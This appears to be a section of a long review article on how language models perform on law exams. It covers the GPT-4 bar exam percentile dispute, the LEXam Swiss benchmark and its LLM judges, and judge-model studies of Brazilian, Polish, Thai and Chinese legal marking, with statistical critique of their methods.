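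| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The bottom-right figure is the roughest. To calculate it, Martínez excluded everyone who scored below 135 on the essays, although some of them would have passed because of their MBE scores.

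Every row uses the same answers and marks, so GPT-4's written work drops from the 69th percentile to the 15th only because the comparison group changes. None of these figures depends on a claim that the essays were badly marked.

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither reason addresses the objection about February. The July chart that Martínez used also predates the pandemic, so weaker recent candidates can't explain the gap between the 90th percentile and the 68th.

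### The dispute over essay marks

In the abstract of the 2023 preprint, Martínez discusses only the percentiles, and the reply that Reuters reported also covers only those. In the abstract of the 2024 version, Martínez also questions whether the essays deserved 4.2 out of 6.

Martínez lists three departures from official marking. First, Katz and colleagues did not report using a rubric. They used the representative good answers instead, but these came without grades. Maryland's examiners describe them as neither average passes nor necessarily perfect, so an essay that matched one could deserve a 4 or a 6. Second, the two markers did not report any training in bar exam grading. Third, they skipped the calibration exercise and knew whose answers they were reading. They did send blinded samples to other lawyers, who gave grades that were as high or higher, but Martínez points out that those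 lawyers presumably had no rubric or calibration either.

The 140 points that Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4's written work match a simple proportion, since 4.2 out of 6 is 70 percent, and 70 percent of the 200 written points is 140. But a real candidate's points depend on how other candidates did. If the average grade in a state were 3.5, a 4.2 would scale to more than the 143.8 points that Martínez used as the average, and if the average grade were 4.5, it would scale to less. So even if 4.2 was the right grade, the percentile for GPT-4's written work could be higher or lower than the 42nd.

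Errors in the essay marks matter much more for the percentile than for the pass. Martínez calculates that 9 fewer points on the written half would lower GPT-4 from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time candidates. On the proportional conversion, 9 points is about a quarter of a grade per answer. The total would fall to 270 only if the markers had been too generous by more than 0.8 of a grade per answer on average. Random errors would partly cancel out over eight questions, so only consistent leniency is likely to produce an error that large. Blinding and calibration are meant to prevent such leniency, but Martínez agrees that the essay scores would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to overturn the pass.

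Katz and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not replicate the NCBE's process. They argued that an error big enough to change their conclusions was unlikely, given the good answers, their debates and the outside readers. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that GPT-4 passed, but it doesn't support a precise percentile.

The multiple-choice score was much easier to check. Martínez bought the same official questions, ran GPT-4 on them fifty times and marked the answers with the official key. GPT-4 scored 75.6 percent, almost the same as the original 75.7. Depending on the prompt, the score ranged from 70.9 percent with a bare instruction to 79.5 percent with worked examples, but anyone who used the same prompts could expect about the same result.

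Katz and colleagues published GPT-4's essays and their grades, so anyone can mark the essays again. But if a second pair of lawyers gave them a different score, such as 3.6, no agreed standard would show which pair was right. A proper test would mix GPT-4's essays with those of real candidates and have trained graders mark them all without knowing which were GPT-4's. That would also provide the human marks needed for scaling.

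### Law professors' verdicts on newer models

GPT-4's result does not show how well current models perform. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026), a press release for a legal AI product, reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 bar exam questions, which means they answered 88 to 94 percent correctly. Descrybe ran the test and has an interest in making these models look weak. A 2026 paper, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, reports a language model's first perfect score on an official law school admission test.

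Open questions showed a weakness in GPT-4 that the bar exam had mostly not revealed. In *Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam*, Barros, Moore and Barros-King (2025) gave GPT-4 a property law exam from Stetson University. In one question, Beth sells land to Carl with a deed that reserves a right for a neighbour, Abe, to use a driveway across it. Most states don't let a seller reserve such a right for a third person. GPT-4 missed this rule when the question asked only for the legal issues, and listed general points about rights of way instead. When the question named the rule, GPT-4 explained it well but misapplied an exception and reached the wrong conclusion.

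Bar exam essays usually name the issue. The July 2022 evidence question lists three objections and asks how the court should rule on each. Barros and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's pass reflected the structure of the questions more than its legal ability. They rely on a few essay questions that they judged themselves, but the multiple-choice results also support their conclusion. GPT-4 got only 55 percent of 98 property questions from the course right, compared with about 80 percent of the MBE's property questions.

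GPT-5 largely overcame the weakness in August 2025. It found the issues in all three essay examples without help, although in a second run of one example it wrongly concluded that a landowner had sold her plot. It answered 94 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

Law professors at the University of Maryland gave models their own final exams and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 got three A+s and no grade below a B, while GPT-4-turbo's grades three semesters earlier had ranged from B+ to D. o3 did less well in administrative law because its training data predated a Supreme Court decision that overruled a central case, and in secured transactions because the professors had forgotten to give it some of the instructions.

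A year later, GPT-5.5 got grades from A+ to B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The professors saw no noticeable improvement over o3 and suggested that progress might be levelling off, though they warned that the sample was small. The grading scale may also hide progress, because a model that already gets an A+ cannot get a higher grade. It is also unclear from the summaries whether the marking was blind. In 2025 the professors had planned to put AI answers through the normal exam software the following semester to grade them "truly blindly".

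The best blind evidence comes from shorter answers, like those a professor might give a student in office hours. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen contracts professors answered questions from a set of 40 and then compared anonymous pairs of answers. Across 2,918 comparisons, they preferred answers from two Google systems to their peers' answers about 75 percent of the time. They flagged 3.5 percent of the AI answers as harmful to students' learning, compared with 12 percent of the professors' answers. The researchers adjusted the AI answers to match the length and structure of the human ones, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. The professors still tended to prefer longer answers, but differences in style explained only part of the AI advantage.

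The professors agreed on about 65 percent of comparisons for hypothetical cases and 77 percent for policy questions. Salinas and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a shared professional standard, because agreement was higher than a general preference for AI answers would produce. But two people who each picked the AI answer at random 75 percent of the time would agree on about 63 percent of pairs. The evidence for a shared standard is therefore fairly good for policy questions but weak for hypothetical cases, which are closer to an exam essay.

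The researchers also tested a judge model, Meta's Llama-4 Maverick, against the professors' majority vote. It matched the majority about as well as the most closely aligned professor. They then used it to rank newer systems. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every model ranked above the human instructors.

Models may also be able to mark law students' exams. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, the law professor Eric Posner describes "a very high correlation" between his exam grades and ChatGPT's, although he gave it little guidance. ChatGPT could still have given many students a different grade than he did.

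## Swiss law exams: LEXam's open and multiple-choice questions

Posner compared ChatGPT's exam grades with his own only informally. LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law school exams, uses judge models to mark all its open answers, and its developers checked those judges against three trained lawyers. They also used LEXam's thousands of multiple-choice questions to measure how much the number of options affects scores.

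In *LEXam*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) collected 340 exams in German or English from 116 courses taught at the University of Zurich between 2016 and 2023. The courses include Swiss tax law, legal history and international arbitration. The benchmark has 2,841 open questions, each with the professor's model answer as its reference, and 4,696 multiple-choice questions. The researchers generated the multiple-choice questions by taking apart and recombining the exams' original 398 multiple-choice and 363 true-or-false questions.

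### How 761 exam questions became 4,696

The researchers split each multiple-choice question into its facts and a set of statements about them. They then drew two to five statements at random and used combinations of them as the options. They grouped the true-or-false questions into similar sets.

Suppose an exam asked about the grower and the shop that accepted the apples only if delivery was free. It might list four statements:

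1. The shop's reply is a counter-offer. (true)
2. The parties have a contract. (false)
3. The grower may sell the apples elsewhere. (true)
4. The shop can still accept the original offer. (false)

One generated question could use statements 1, 2 and 3. Its correct option is "1 and 3", and the wrong options come from the seven other combinations, such as "only 1", "2 and 3" or "none". Another could use statements 2 and 3, with "only 3" as the correct option. Four statements can produce eleven such questions, and statement 2 appears in seven of them. Mistaking the shop's reply for an acceptance could by itself make a model answer most of those seven incorrectly.

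The generated questions are therefore not independent, and 4,696 of them provide much less information than 4,696 separately written ones. The published margins of error don't seem to account for this. On one set of 385 questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.61 percent with a standard error of 2.37 points, which is what the usual formula gives for 385 independent questions. The benchmark has about six generated questions for every original one, so in the extreme case where models got each group of six all right or all wrong, the true standard error would be about 2.4 times as large.

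### More options, lower scores

Those 385 questions come from an experiment that varied the number of answer options. Each question has five statements, and Fan and colleagues gave seven models the same facts and statements with 4, 8, 16 or 32 options. Every model's score fell with each increase in the number of options. The table shows four of the seven models.

| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
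|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.61% | 51.56% | 45.24% | 35.62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.92% | 48.59% | 40.38% | 33.02% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.57% | 36.07% | 28.92% | 16.03% |
| GPT-4o | 53.73% | 36.42% | 22.55% | 21.81% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 3.13% |

Fan and colleagues see signs of guessing and reliance on spurious signals, and they warn that ordinary multiple-choice tests may give overly optimistic results. The warning is sound, but a model with steady legal knowledge that used no such shortcuts would also do worse with more answer choices.

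Five true-or-false statements have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of answers. The 32-option version lists all of them, so a model can't use the list to rule any out, and it is right only if it judges all five statements correctly. If it judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p⁵. Gemini's score of 35.62 percent corresponds to a p of about 81 percent.

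With four options, the same model can misjudge one statement and still answer correctly, because the combination that matches its judgments is usually not listed and the closest option may well be the right one. A model that judges 81 percent of statements correctly and always picks the option closest to its judgments would score about 71 percent with four options, 56 percent with eight and 44 percent with sixteen. Gemini scored 69, 52 and 45 percent. Scores of 69 percent and 36 percent can therefore reflect the same knowledge of Swiss law.

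This account does not fit DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model. It scored 59 percent with four options, while the same calculation predicts 52, so short lists may have helped it in some other way. It scored higher than GPT-4o with four options and lower with 32, but neither gap is much larger than chance could produce.

LEXam also reports that models did worse in German than in English, and that the gap grew with the number of options. With 32 options, Gemini scored 49.6 percent in English and 27.6 percent in German. But the set has 137 English questions, and exactly 137 questions come from one course, an introduction to Swiss law. Gemini's scores on English questions and on "interdisciplinary" questions, the category that includes this course, are identical. The comparison therefore seems to be between an introductory course and specialised ones, such as corporate tax and criminal procedure,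 and language may explain little of the gap.

Two people answered 30 four-option questions on Swiss law as a human comparison. A bachelor's student got 60 percent right and a jurist with doctoral-level training got 80 percent. GPT-5, the best model on the full four-option set, scored 62.65 percent. Fan and colleagues take this as a preliminary sign that people with advanced legal training still outperformed the models of the time, though one jurist and 30 questions are weak evidence.

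### Rankings on the two halves

Twelve of the models, most of them small or older, answered both the open questions and the 16-option questions. The open-question scores are out of 100.

| Model | Open score | Open rank | 16-option accuracy | 16-option rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 60.32 | 1 | 40.95% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 56.53 | 2 | 41.15% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51.74 | 3 | 29.67% | 4 |
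| Gemma-3-12B | 41.29 | 4 | 14.88% | 9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.27 | 5 | 26.07% | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.00 | 6 | 30.25% | 3 |
| Phi-4 | 38.54 | 7 | 21.40% | 8 |
| Apertus-70B | 34.70 | 8 | 11.67% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.12 | 9 | 22.67% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 27.25 | 10 | 28.89% | 5 |
| Apertus-8B | 22.44 | 11 | 7.49% | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.00 | 12 | 12.35% | 10 |

The rank correlation between model scores on the open and multiple-choice questions is 0.71. The same models lead on both, but the middle rankings differ a lot. Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, ranks fourth on the open questions and ninth on multiple choice, while OpenAI's GPT-5-nano ranks tenth on the open questions and fifth on multiple choice. GPT-5-nano's open score may be partly due to the test settings. Reasoning models had a limit of 8,192 tokens (word fragments) for their reasoning and answer together, and GPT-5-nano's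 marks varied unusually widely between questions, as they would if it sometimes reached the limit before answering.

GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini finished in the same order on the four-option questions as on the open questions.

Some of the movement between the open and multiple-choice halves comes from the different areas of law they cover. Private law makes up 43.5 percent of the open test questions but only 11.5 percent of the multiple-choice ones. The shares for criminal law are 9 and 27 percent. A model that is good at contracts and weak on criminal law would do better on the open half even if the format made no difference.

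The scores alone cannot support Fan and colleagues' conclusion that models struggle particularly with open questions. GPT-5 scored 70.20 out of 100 on the open questions and 62.65 percent on the four-option multiple-choice questions, but partial marks make the two numbers hard to compare, as they did in LHMKE.

### Three judges and the lowest mark

Two of the researchers, both with doctoral-level legal training, wrote the instructions for the judge models. They tested the instructions with GPT-4o on answers from a range of courses and revised them until they were satisfied with the marking. Each judge model compares an answer with the professor's, writes an explanation and feedback, and gives a mark from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

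The instructions tie the mark closely to the reference answer. An answer that correctly covers two of the reference answer's four points should get about 0.5. If the professor has noted that arguments in either direction are acceptable, the judge must accept both. Answers should cite statutes exactly, down to the paragraph or letter, and the researchers tuned the instructions to penalize invented citations, which weaker models often produced. The judge should generally also deduct marks for material not in the reference answer, unless it is certain that the material is correct and relevant.

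One question concerns a contract between A and B, who live in Switzerland, and C, who lives in France. The contract sends disputes to "arbitration in Switzerland" or to the French courts. B wants to start arbitration against A, and the question is whether the Swiss act on private international law governs the validity of the arbitration clause. The professor's answer cites article 176, which requires at least one party from outside Switzerland. According to the Swiss supreme court, only the parties to the proceedings count. A and B both live in Switzerland, so the act does not apply. The judge gave 0.2 to the model's answer, which cited article 193 and concluded that the act does apply.

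Three judge models mark every answer: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The final mark is the lowest of the three, which is meant to stop one lenient judge from inflating a mark, especially for its own answers or those of related models.

Taking the minimum of the judges' scores also penalizes answers on which they disagree. The average of the three judges' scores is nearly the same for GPT-5 (77.4) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (77.3), and with GPT-4o as the only judge, Gemini would have ranked first. But under the minimum rule, GPT-5 leads by 70.20 to 67.40 because the judges disagreed more about Gemini's answers.

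The evidence that the judges favour their own answers is weaker than Fan and colleagues suggest. Qwen3-32B gave its own answers 56.71 on average, while the other two judges gave them about 45. But it was at least as lenient with other weak models. It gave GPT-OSS-20B's answers 51.69, while GPT-4o gave them 35.40. General leniency towards poor answers would explain both gaps.

### Three lawyers and fifty answers

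To check the judges, three of the paper's co-authors each spent about ten hours independently marking the same 50 answers on a scale from 0 to 10. All three had a Swiss master's degree in law and had finished or were working on a doctorate. The answers came from models of varying quality, including some deliberately weak ones.

Between pairs of qualified graders, the correlation averaged 0.70 and the quadratic weighted kappa averaged 0.49. The mean absolute error between their scores was 1.95 points on a ten-point scale. Fan and colleagues call this substantial agreement. It is respectable for law, but in many exams a two-point difference would separate a comfortable pass from a fail. The correlation is much higher than the kappa, probably because some graders were stricter than others but ranked the answers similarly.

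The lawyers had much the same task as the judges. They saw the judges' instructions and scored how well each answer matched the model solution, giving 5 points to an answer that reproduced about half of the relevant content. The main difference was that the lawyers did not deduct marks for additional material if it was legally sound.

### The alternative annotator test

The researchers then asked whether the combined judge could replace one of the lawyers. They used a procedure that Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed for that decision. An agreement figure such as a kappa of 0.49 comes with no pass mark, while this test ends in a yes or a no. LEXam's version has five steps:

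1. Set aside one expert, and average the other two experts' marks for each answer.
2. Compare the distances from that average. If the other two gave 6 and 8, the average is 7. If the judge gave 6 and the expert set aside gave 4, the judge wins that answer.
3. Count the wins over all 50 answers, and test whether the judge's lead is larger than chance would explain.
4. Repeat with each of the other experts set aside, and tighten the significance threshold to allow for running three tests.
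5. Work out the share of experts the judge has beaten. It passes if the share is at least half, which with three experts means beating two.

Calderon and colleagues allow a tolerance in step 3 because a model is much cheaper than a person. They suggest 0.2 when the humans are experts, so a judge can pass even if it wins somewhat less often than the experts do. Fan and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, which is stricter.

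| Expert set aside | Judge closer | Expert closer | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 36 | 14 | 0.002 |
| Expert 2 | 34 | 16 | 0.009 |
| Expert 3 | 37 | 13 | 0.001 |

The combined judge beat all three experts. It is unclear how LEXam handled ties. Calderon and colleagues count a tie as a win for both sides, but in LEXam the two sides' wins always add up to 50, so any ties must have gone to one side or the other. Ties are likely when everyone marks on a ten-point scale. If six of the judge's 34 wins over Expert 2 were ties, that result would no longer be significant, although the judge could still pass based on its results against the other two experts.

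LEXam tested twelve judges and combinations of judges. On their own, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat all three experts, GPT-4o beat two, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B beat none. The paper's main text says that taking the lower of DeepSeek-V3's and Qwen3-32B's scores surpasses human judges, but its detailed results show that this combination also beat none of the experts at zero tolerance and passed only with a tolerance of 0.15.

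LEXam also tested imaginary markers that gave every answer the same mark. None passed, but a marker that always gave 3 or always gave 4 did at least as well as the expert on 50.7 percent of comparisons, against 52.7 percent for Qwen3-32B. An expert's mark was so often far from the other two that a constant mark could do at least as well about half the time.

### Closeness to the experts and legal correctness

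The test measures how closely a judge's marks match those of the experts as a group. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge by this standard always gives the average of the experts' marks. If two experts miss a flaw in an answer and a third catches it, the third scores lower than any judge that also misses it. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the test, explicitly warns that such a test cannot detect errors a model shares with the human graders.

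In LEXam, the judges and the lawyers all mark against the professor's answer, so they share a source of error. In the arbitration question, for example, the professor's notes call the supreme court's view disputed, and since 2021 the act has adopted the opposite view, under which C's home in France would count. A judge or lawyer following the reference answer may therefore mark down an answer that states the current law correctly. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that some reference answers may be out of date.

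The small sample is a less serious problem than it looks. Winning 36 of 50 comparisons is a rate of 72 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 58 to 83 percent. Omar and colleagues recommend about 100 items for their version of the test, but in their simulations, judges worse than the humans passed less than 5 percent of the time even with small samples. Adding items mainly made good judges more likely to pass. However, 50 answers across 32 areas of law leave only one or two per area, too few to show whether the judge is reliable in a particular area such as tax law.

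A bigger weakness is that the researchers chose their combination of judges after seeing how the candidates did on the same 50 answers, picking the cheapest one that beat all three experts. Choosing this way tends to inflate the winner's score, and the p-values do not correct for that. Testing the combination on a second set of marked answers would have shown whether its advantage held up. Still, two single models also beat every expert, so luck in choosing the combination is unlikely to fully explain the result.

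The judges' marks also tended to differ most from the experts' marks on answers that divided the experts. This is partly because the average of three widely spread marks is an imprecise reference. But it means that the judges are most dependable on clearly good and clearly bad answers, and bad answers were deliberately included in the sample. Two strong models may differ mainly on borderline answers, where the judges are less dependable.

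Fan and colleagues have reasonable grounds for using the judges anyway. Word-matching methods would be a poor substitute in law. The professors' answers give the judges legal knowledge they might otherwise lack. The three judges come from different companies, and the combination passed without any tolerance. At twelve minutes an answer, one lawyer would need nearly 18,000 hours to mark the 2,541 test questions for all 35 models, while the researchers spent about $100 on GPT-4o's share of the marking. They also published the lawyers' marks, so anyone can test a newer judge against them.

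When the researchers tried including human candidates, the judges' marks matched the experts' less well than they had for models' answers. This was apparently because students write briefly under time pressure, and the researchers had tuned the judges' instructions on longer answers from models. They decided not to compare people with models on the open questions.

Passing on one set of answers is also weak evidence that a judge will pass on another. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 marking and labelling tasks. The models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and task with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. The task mattered more than the choice of model or prompt, so a judge that passes on Zurich's exams needs to be checked again before it marks another country's.

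## Qualifying exams in Brazil and Poland: opposite findings on judge models in law

LEXam's judge models passed their check against three lawyers on university exams. Two other 2025 studies, both using professional exams, reached opposite conclusions about judge models. Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025), in *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, concluded that a strong judge model tracks the official examiners of the Brazilian bar exam. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had a judge model mark judgments written for a Polish exam. The model gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the official committee gave them 8 to 37. Each study compared its judge with official marks on only three exam papers.

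### Brazil: three papers with official marks

Brazilian law graduates must pass a two-stage exam before they can practise. The first stage has 80 multiple-choice questions. For the second, candidates choose one of seven areas of law and write a legal document, such as a lawsuit or an appeal, for 5 points. They also answer four two-part questions worth 1.25 points each, and need 6 points out of 10 to pass. The oab-bench benchmark takes its 105 questions from the written stage of three exams held in 2024.

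For every question, the exam board publishes a model answer with comments and a table of points. One criminal law question concerns a convicted man who has died. The first part is worth 0.65 points: 0.20 for the principle that punishment does not pass to other people, 0.35 for concluding that death ends the punishment, and 0.10 for citing one of the accepted provisions. The second part gives 0.50 points for saying that his conviction can still be reviewed and 0.10 for citing the relevant article.

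The judge was o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. It received the question, the maximum mark, both official documents and the answer. The researchers based its instructions on online videos by legal experts, exam coaches and successful candidates. It had to give each part either zero or full points, and to award the points for a sound argument even if the answer cited the wrong article. Marking one model's answers to the whole benchmark cost $50 to $55. *GreekBarBench* (2025), a similar benchmark for Greek law, attributes this cost to the complexity of the official guidelines.

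For the comparison with examiners, the researchers transcribed three handwritten papers that successful candidates had shared online with their official marks.

| Paper | Official mark | o1 | Average gap per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | 10.00 | 9.80 | 0.04 |
| Labour law | 8.15 | 8.15 | 0.24 |
| Civil law | 6.10 | 7.50 | 0.28 |

The labour law candidate had to write a defence against an employee's claims. The examiner and o1 agreed on 14 of the 15 items in the paper's summary of the marking table. Both gave no points for the candidate's response to a claim about occupational illness. They disagreed about the passage on whether the employee had been forced to resign. The examiner gave it no points, and o1 gave it 0.40 out of 0.50. Pires and colleagues found o1's reading reasonable and point out that examiners make mistakes too. After one exam, 41 percent of the appeals filed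 through a preparatory course succeeded, although candidates with good grounds are presumably more likely to appeal.

On the last short question, o1 gave 0.65 and the examiner gave the full 1.25. Both totals are 8.15 only because o1 gave higher marks elsewhere.

The civil law exam matters more because it was only 0.1 above the pass mark. o1 gave it 1.4 points too many, 1.1 of them for the legal document, and the study has no item-by-item comparison for that document. If o1 added the same 1.4 points to an exam worth 4.6, it would pass. The researchers had no failing exams to test this on, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

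Their abstract describes a "strong correlation with human scores", but the results contain only average gaps. The 15 published pairs of marks have a correlation of 0.98, mainly because the legal document is worth four times as much as a short question. A marker who gave every answer 80 percent without reading it would reach 0.96. When each mark is converted to a share of the points available, the correlation between o1 and the examiners is 0.81.

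### Poland: three judgments and one committee

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates to join it must already have passed a professional exam, for instance as a judge or attorney, and have five years' experience. They answer 50 multiple-choice questions worth 100 points, write a judgment in two hours for another 100, and attend an interview. The judgment passes if it gets at least 50 points and has no "cardinal errors".

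Karp and colleagues gave the 2025 exam to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish open model with 11 billion parameters, after the human candidates had finished it. The models had the same time limits as the candidates, but they could search a database of statutes and earlier rulings. On the multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1 got 74 percent and Bielik got 70 percent. Claude got 40 percent because its system answered only 30 questions in time. All three failed the written part.

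In the written case, a buyer had rejected a company's offer partly because of an incomplete document. According to the answer key, article 107(2) of the procurement law required the buyer to ask for the missing material, so the company should win its appeal. Bielik's judgment relied on article 107(3), which restricts supplementing documents. It also lacked a complete header and signatures, named the wrong number of adjudicators, and was dated before the appeal. The committee gave it 8 points out of 100, including none of the 30 for legal provisions.

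GPT-4o, the judge model, was given the same maximum points for each criterion, a twelve-point answer key and instructions to mark with the critical eye of a senior judge. It gave Bielik's judgment 85 points, including 28 of the 30 for legal provisions. It took off 2 points because the judgment discussed the wrong paragraph of article 107, which it called "a minor discrepancy". It didn't mention the wrong number of adjudicators, although the key covers that too.

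Karp and colleagues attribute the inflated marks to the model's inability to analyse the substance of a judgment. That explanation fits the error the model missed. For article 107, though, the model found the problem the committee considered central but misjudged how many marks to deduct for it.

### The same judge in both studies

Pires and colleagues had also tried GPT-4o as a judge but rejected it because it added up points incorrectly and once gave 2 points for a question worth 1.25. Their tests allow a comparison of GPT-4o as a judge in both countries. The table converts all marks to a scale of 100.

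| Paper | Official mark | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, criminal law | 100 | 103.5 | +3.5 |
| Brazil, labour law | 81.5 | 73.5 | −8 |
| Brazil, civil law | 61 | 77.5 | +16.5 |
| Poland, GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | +51 |
| Poland, Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | +60 |
| Poland, Bielik | 8 | 85 | +77 |

GPT-4o's marks correlate with the official ones at 0.78 for the Brazilian papers and 0.80 for the Polish ones. Three papers are far too few for a reliable correlation, but from correlations alone, GPT-4o could have seemed an equally good judge in both countries.

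A stronger judge would probably have helped in Poland, since o1's total scores had smaller errors than GPT-4o's on all three Brazilian exam papers. But the choice of judge can't explain most of the contrast, because GPT-4o's largest error in Brazil was 16.5 points and its smallest in Poland was 51.

The quality of the answers explains more of the difference. All three Brazilian papers had passed, so a generous judge could overrate them only a little, and it could not overrate the perfect criminal law paper at all. A judge that gave every paper 88 without reading it would have an average error of 15 points on the Brazilian papers and 63 on the Polish ones. GPT-4o's average errors were 9 and 63, so on the Polish papers it was no more accurate than that hypothetical judge.

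Language seems less important. GPT-4o may well be better at Portuguese than Polish, but it understood Bielik's judgment well enough to find the wrong paragraph. The committee's attitude might also have contributed. Its members knew that AI had written the judgments, and the paper has no marks for human candidates to show how strict the committee usually is. The members said the texts were so poor that knowing this made no difference. Many of the faults they listed, such as citations of nonexistent articles, are easy to verify, so bias is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points.

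The researchers also held judge models to different standards. Pires and colleagues looked at average gaps and called o1's alignment "reasonable", but noted that it might need calibration in borderline cases. Karp and colleagues wrote that law requires marking that is "always correct", not correct on average. o1 also fails by that standard, because of the civil law paper. The American dispute over GPT-4's essays involved a similar distinction, since the marks were accurate enough to show a pass but too rough for a percentile.

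### How much a missing article should cost

The marking guides differ most clearly in how they treat citations. In the Brazilian criminal law question, the two citations are worth 0.20 of the 1.25 points, so a candidate who makes the right argument but cites the wrong articles loses 16 percent of the points. The criteria GPT-4o received in Poland assign 30 points to legal provisions but do not specify how many to deduct for relying on the wrong one. They also omit the rule that a cardinal error fails the whole judgment.

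In the Thai study *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 judge models marked the same 15 answers to bar exam questions. The examiners and models all had the official marking regulation and a reference answer. The regulation gives 0 to 1 points out of 10 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning, and 7 to 8 for a correct conclusion with good reasoning. It does not specify which range applies when the reasoning leaves out the decisive section of the law.

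Three answers had this flaw. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of markers and, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The examiners' alpha was 0.73 on the other twelve answers but 0.36 on all fifteen. For three leading judge models, alpha was 0.79 on the twelve and 0.77 on all fifteen.

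The models agreed with one another because they scored the answers much as most of the examiners did. On the three disputed answers, 22 of the 26 models gave an average of at least 5 points, and none matched the strict examiner's scores. That examiner would have found nearly every model far too lenient, much as the Polish committee did, while the other two would have found most of them acceptable. The models also marked essays in Thai, which is further evidence that language was not the main problem in Poland.

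Agreement between models and human graders can vary even when the model has a detailed guide. *GradeLegal* (2026) tested 27 models on grading German law exams. With a sample solution and a rubric, the best quadratic weighted kappa was 0.91 in public law but 0.60 in criminal law. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of up to 0.93 with the human grader in American law schools when the model has a detailed rubric. However, a model could reach that correlation even if it marked every student too high.

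### LexRubric: nineteen small decisions per answer

If vague criteria were the main problem in Poland, breaking them into small yes-or-no decisions should help. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for 649 open questions about Chinese law, 473 from real requests for legal advice and 176 from exam questions written by legal experts. Experts wrote about 19 criteria per question, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The judge, a fairly small open-weight model (Qwen3.6-27B), checks only whether the answer meets each criterion, one at a time.

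Three legal experts marked six models' answers to 50 of the questions. On average, the judge agreed with an expert on 79.36 percent of criteria, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.589. These figures imply chance agreement of about 50 percent, so a large majority of "met" verdicts did not inflate the result. A judge that approved almost everything, as GPT-4o nearly did in Poland, would have had a kappa close to zero.

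But at that rate, the judge and an expert still disagree on about four criteria in a typical answer. One question is whether two people who produced and mailed counterfeit cigarettes committed the crime of making or selling fake trademark labels. One criterion gives 7 points for saying that they may be suspected of a different crime, such as selling counterfeit goods. The model's answer described their conduct as more consistent with that kind of crime. The judge decided that this was not direct enough and gave no points, although a lawyer could reasonably have accepted it. The answer met the other four criteria, so this verdict determines whether it gets 31 or 38 out of 38.

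LexRubric therefore supports the view that detailed criteria keep a judge model from approving bad answers wholesale, but it doesn't show how much they help. Measuring that would have required the same judge to mark the same answers using only broad criteria. The paper also doesn't report how often the three experts agreed with one another, so it is unclear whether the judge does as well as another expert would.

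### Ranking models and marking one answer

A judge model that is unreliable on single answers can still rank models correctly, particularly if it inflates all their scores equally. The oab-bench results below illustrate this. The last column assumes that o1 inflated scores on every paper by as much as it did on the civil law one, and subtracts 1.4 points from each.

| Model | Average mark | Exams passed, out of 21 | Exams passed with 1.4 points less |
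|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.93 | 21 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 6.87 | 18 | 9 |
| Sabiá-3 | 6.55 | 16 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.21 | 5 | 0 |

The order is the same in both columns, but Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, goes from passing most of the exams to failing nearly all of them. The assumption behind this drop is pessimistic, because o1's marks were not too high on the other two papers. Newer models have more room for error, averaging up to 9.05 in the *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026).

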